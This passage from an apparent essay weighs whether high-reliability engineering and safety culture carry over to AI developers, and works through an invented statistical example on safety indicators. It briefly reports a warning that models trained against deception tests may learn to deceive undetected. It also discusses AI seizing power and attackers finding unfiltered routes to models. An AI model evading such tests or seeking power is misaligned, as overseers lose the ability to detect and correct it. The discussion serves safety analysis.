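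Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that this proves little. Complete evidence of drift exists only after a disaster, and the departures of safety researchers and the revisions to safety policies would also fit companies that are learning. They suggest a partial test based on whether policy changes follow new safety information, as they should if companies are learning, or competitors' moves, as they should if companies are drifting. A competitor's release is often both a competitive move and a source of new safety information, so the test would need data on many policy revisions.

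Tier 4 data could test this more directly. If release pressure is eroding safety work, overdue actions should pile up in the weeks before each launch. If the pressure is only temporary, they should fall again afterwards. A backlog that is larger after each launch than after the previous one would be a sign of drift.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that large technology companies already run complex, constantly changing services very reliably, using site reliability engineering. The paper makes this point in reply to the common objection that software changes too fast for methods from older industries. The main tool of site reliability engineering is the error budget, an agreed amount of failure. A service with a 99.9% availability target can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it uses up that budget, the company delays new features.

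Kroll and colleagues think this works mainly because executives commit to the limit in advance and have to explain any decision to override it. A developer could do the same with tier 3, for example by postponing launches whenever more than 2% of inspected safeguards had faults. But a company loses customers and income when it has an outage, while much of the harm from AI would fall on other people. Kroll and colleagues accept that outside pressure, such as regulation, may be necessary when a company's interests conflict with safety. They also warn that a company can't install a safety culture like software, and that documents and audits can become empty rituals.

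### Arguments that it doesn't

Old safety data becomes less useful as AI changes. A refinery can use decades of records on how valves fail, but a developer's next model may fail in ways that none of its predecessors did. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) lists limited trial-and-error learning as a trait of high-reliability organizations, but AI developers rely heavily on trial and error because they often learn what a model can do only after training it.

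Training can also make the measurements less reliable, a risk that doesn't arise when inspecting equipment such as a valve. The engineer writing for MIRI warns that if developers train a model to pass tests for deception, it may learn to deceive without being caught. The tests would then miss a failure they could previously detect.

Attackers create another difference, because filters that cover almost all traffic can protect well against accidents but poorly against a determined person. Suppose a company has 100 routes to its models, with equal traffic on each, and filters 99 of them. An accidental request for something dangerous has a 1% chance of taking the unfiltered route, but an attacker who tries all 100 will find it. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a determined person could probably have got a job at one of its contractor firms, and through it access to models without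 the biological filters.

Byrnes (2026), in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI*, makes a deeper objection. Engineers who build a highly reliable sensor know exactly what it should do in every situation that matters. Nobody could write such a specification for a future AI that founds and runs companies on its own, because it would be valuable for doing things nobody had thought of. Developers also can't safely test it when it has a real chance to seize lasting power, which is when its behavior matters most. Byrnes compares this to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain.

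If Byrnes is right, the worst case may happen without any smaller failures first. Tiers 2 and 3 could stay low for years because the models had not yet been in a situation where they would behave differently. Byrnes still considers the methods of high-reliability engineering the bare minimum for getting a new system right the first time, but he thinks nobody yet knows how to apply them to such an AI.

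A commenter replied that AI companies do write long specifications of how their models should behave, and that these grow as the models improve. Another suggested aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as resisting a particular kind of attack. Byrnes thinks this would be better than nothing, but that the reliability wouldn't carry over to unfamiliar conditions.

Safety culture may be harder to transfer from other industries than engineering is. Refinery workers can die in an explosion at their own plant, which gives them a reason to take checks seriously. *Safety culture for AI is important* points out that most AI risks are rare, are in the future or fall on other people, and that people in the field disagree about what the risks are. Checklists and drills, which keep attention on safety in other industries, don't fit most of these risks directly.

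The objections are strongest for new kinds of model behaviour and much weaker for ordinary mistakes. Better routine inspection could have caught the filters that were off for eleven months and the test environments with open internet connections, without any theory of how an advanced AI thinks. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) similarly recommends high-reliability practices but warns that AI will need new ones as well.

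### Testing whether tier 3 predicts tier 2

A tier 3 indicator is useful as a warning only if faults tend to increase before breaches do. Suppose five companies report both tiers for eight quarters. Each company then has seven quarter-to-quarter changes in each tier. Researchers can pair each of a company's first six changes in tier 3 with the next quarter's change in tier 2, which gives 30 pairs across the five companies.

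Say the results, which are invented, look like this:

| Tier 3 in one quarter | Tier 2 rose in the next | Tier 2 didn't rise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Didn't rise | 6 | 9 | 15 |

Breaches rose 60% of the time after an increase in faults and 40% of the time otherwise. This is weak evidence that faults warn of breaches, because if the two tiers were unrelated, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 23% of the time. That figure would fall below 5% only if the split were at least 11 to 4 instead of 9 to 6, so a study of this size would usually miss a real difference between 60% and 40%.

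Even this calculation is too generous, because it treats the 30 pairs as independent. Companies release more capable models at similar times and sometimes use the same testing firm, as Anthropic, Meta and Google did before their 2026 break-ins. If all five companies' figures rose and fell together, there would be only six observations. Assuming each tier was equally likely to rise or fall, the two would then move in the same direction in at least five of the six about 11% of the time by chance.

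A good indicator can also fail the test because people act on it. If a company sees more faulty safeguards and repairs them at once, breaches won't rise in the next quarter, and the indicator will seem to predict nothing. The researchers would need to know how quickly the company fixed each fault. They would also need results from planted faults to tell whether tier 3 rose because there were more faults or because staff found more of them.

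There are too few frontier developers to solve the problem by adding companies, but each could supply more detailed data. If the five companies reported separately for ten teams each, there would be 300 pairs. If the 60% and 40% stayed the same, the probability of getting a result at least this strong by chance would fall to about 0.04%. Teams in one company share managers and tools, so the true probability would be higher, but the evidence would still be much better than before.

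Pooling would require the companies to use the same definitions and to trust someone with the records. Barkett and colleagues recommend an anonymous, no-fault reporting system like aviation's. For this purpose, the body running it would need to know which reports came from the same company and team, even if it published no names. It could then also look for causes that no single company can see, such as a recurring fault in one testing partner's environments. A positive result would apply only to contained breaches, though, because there have been no AI catastrophes to test the indicator against.
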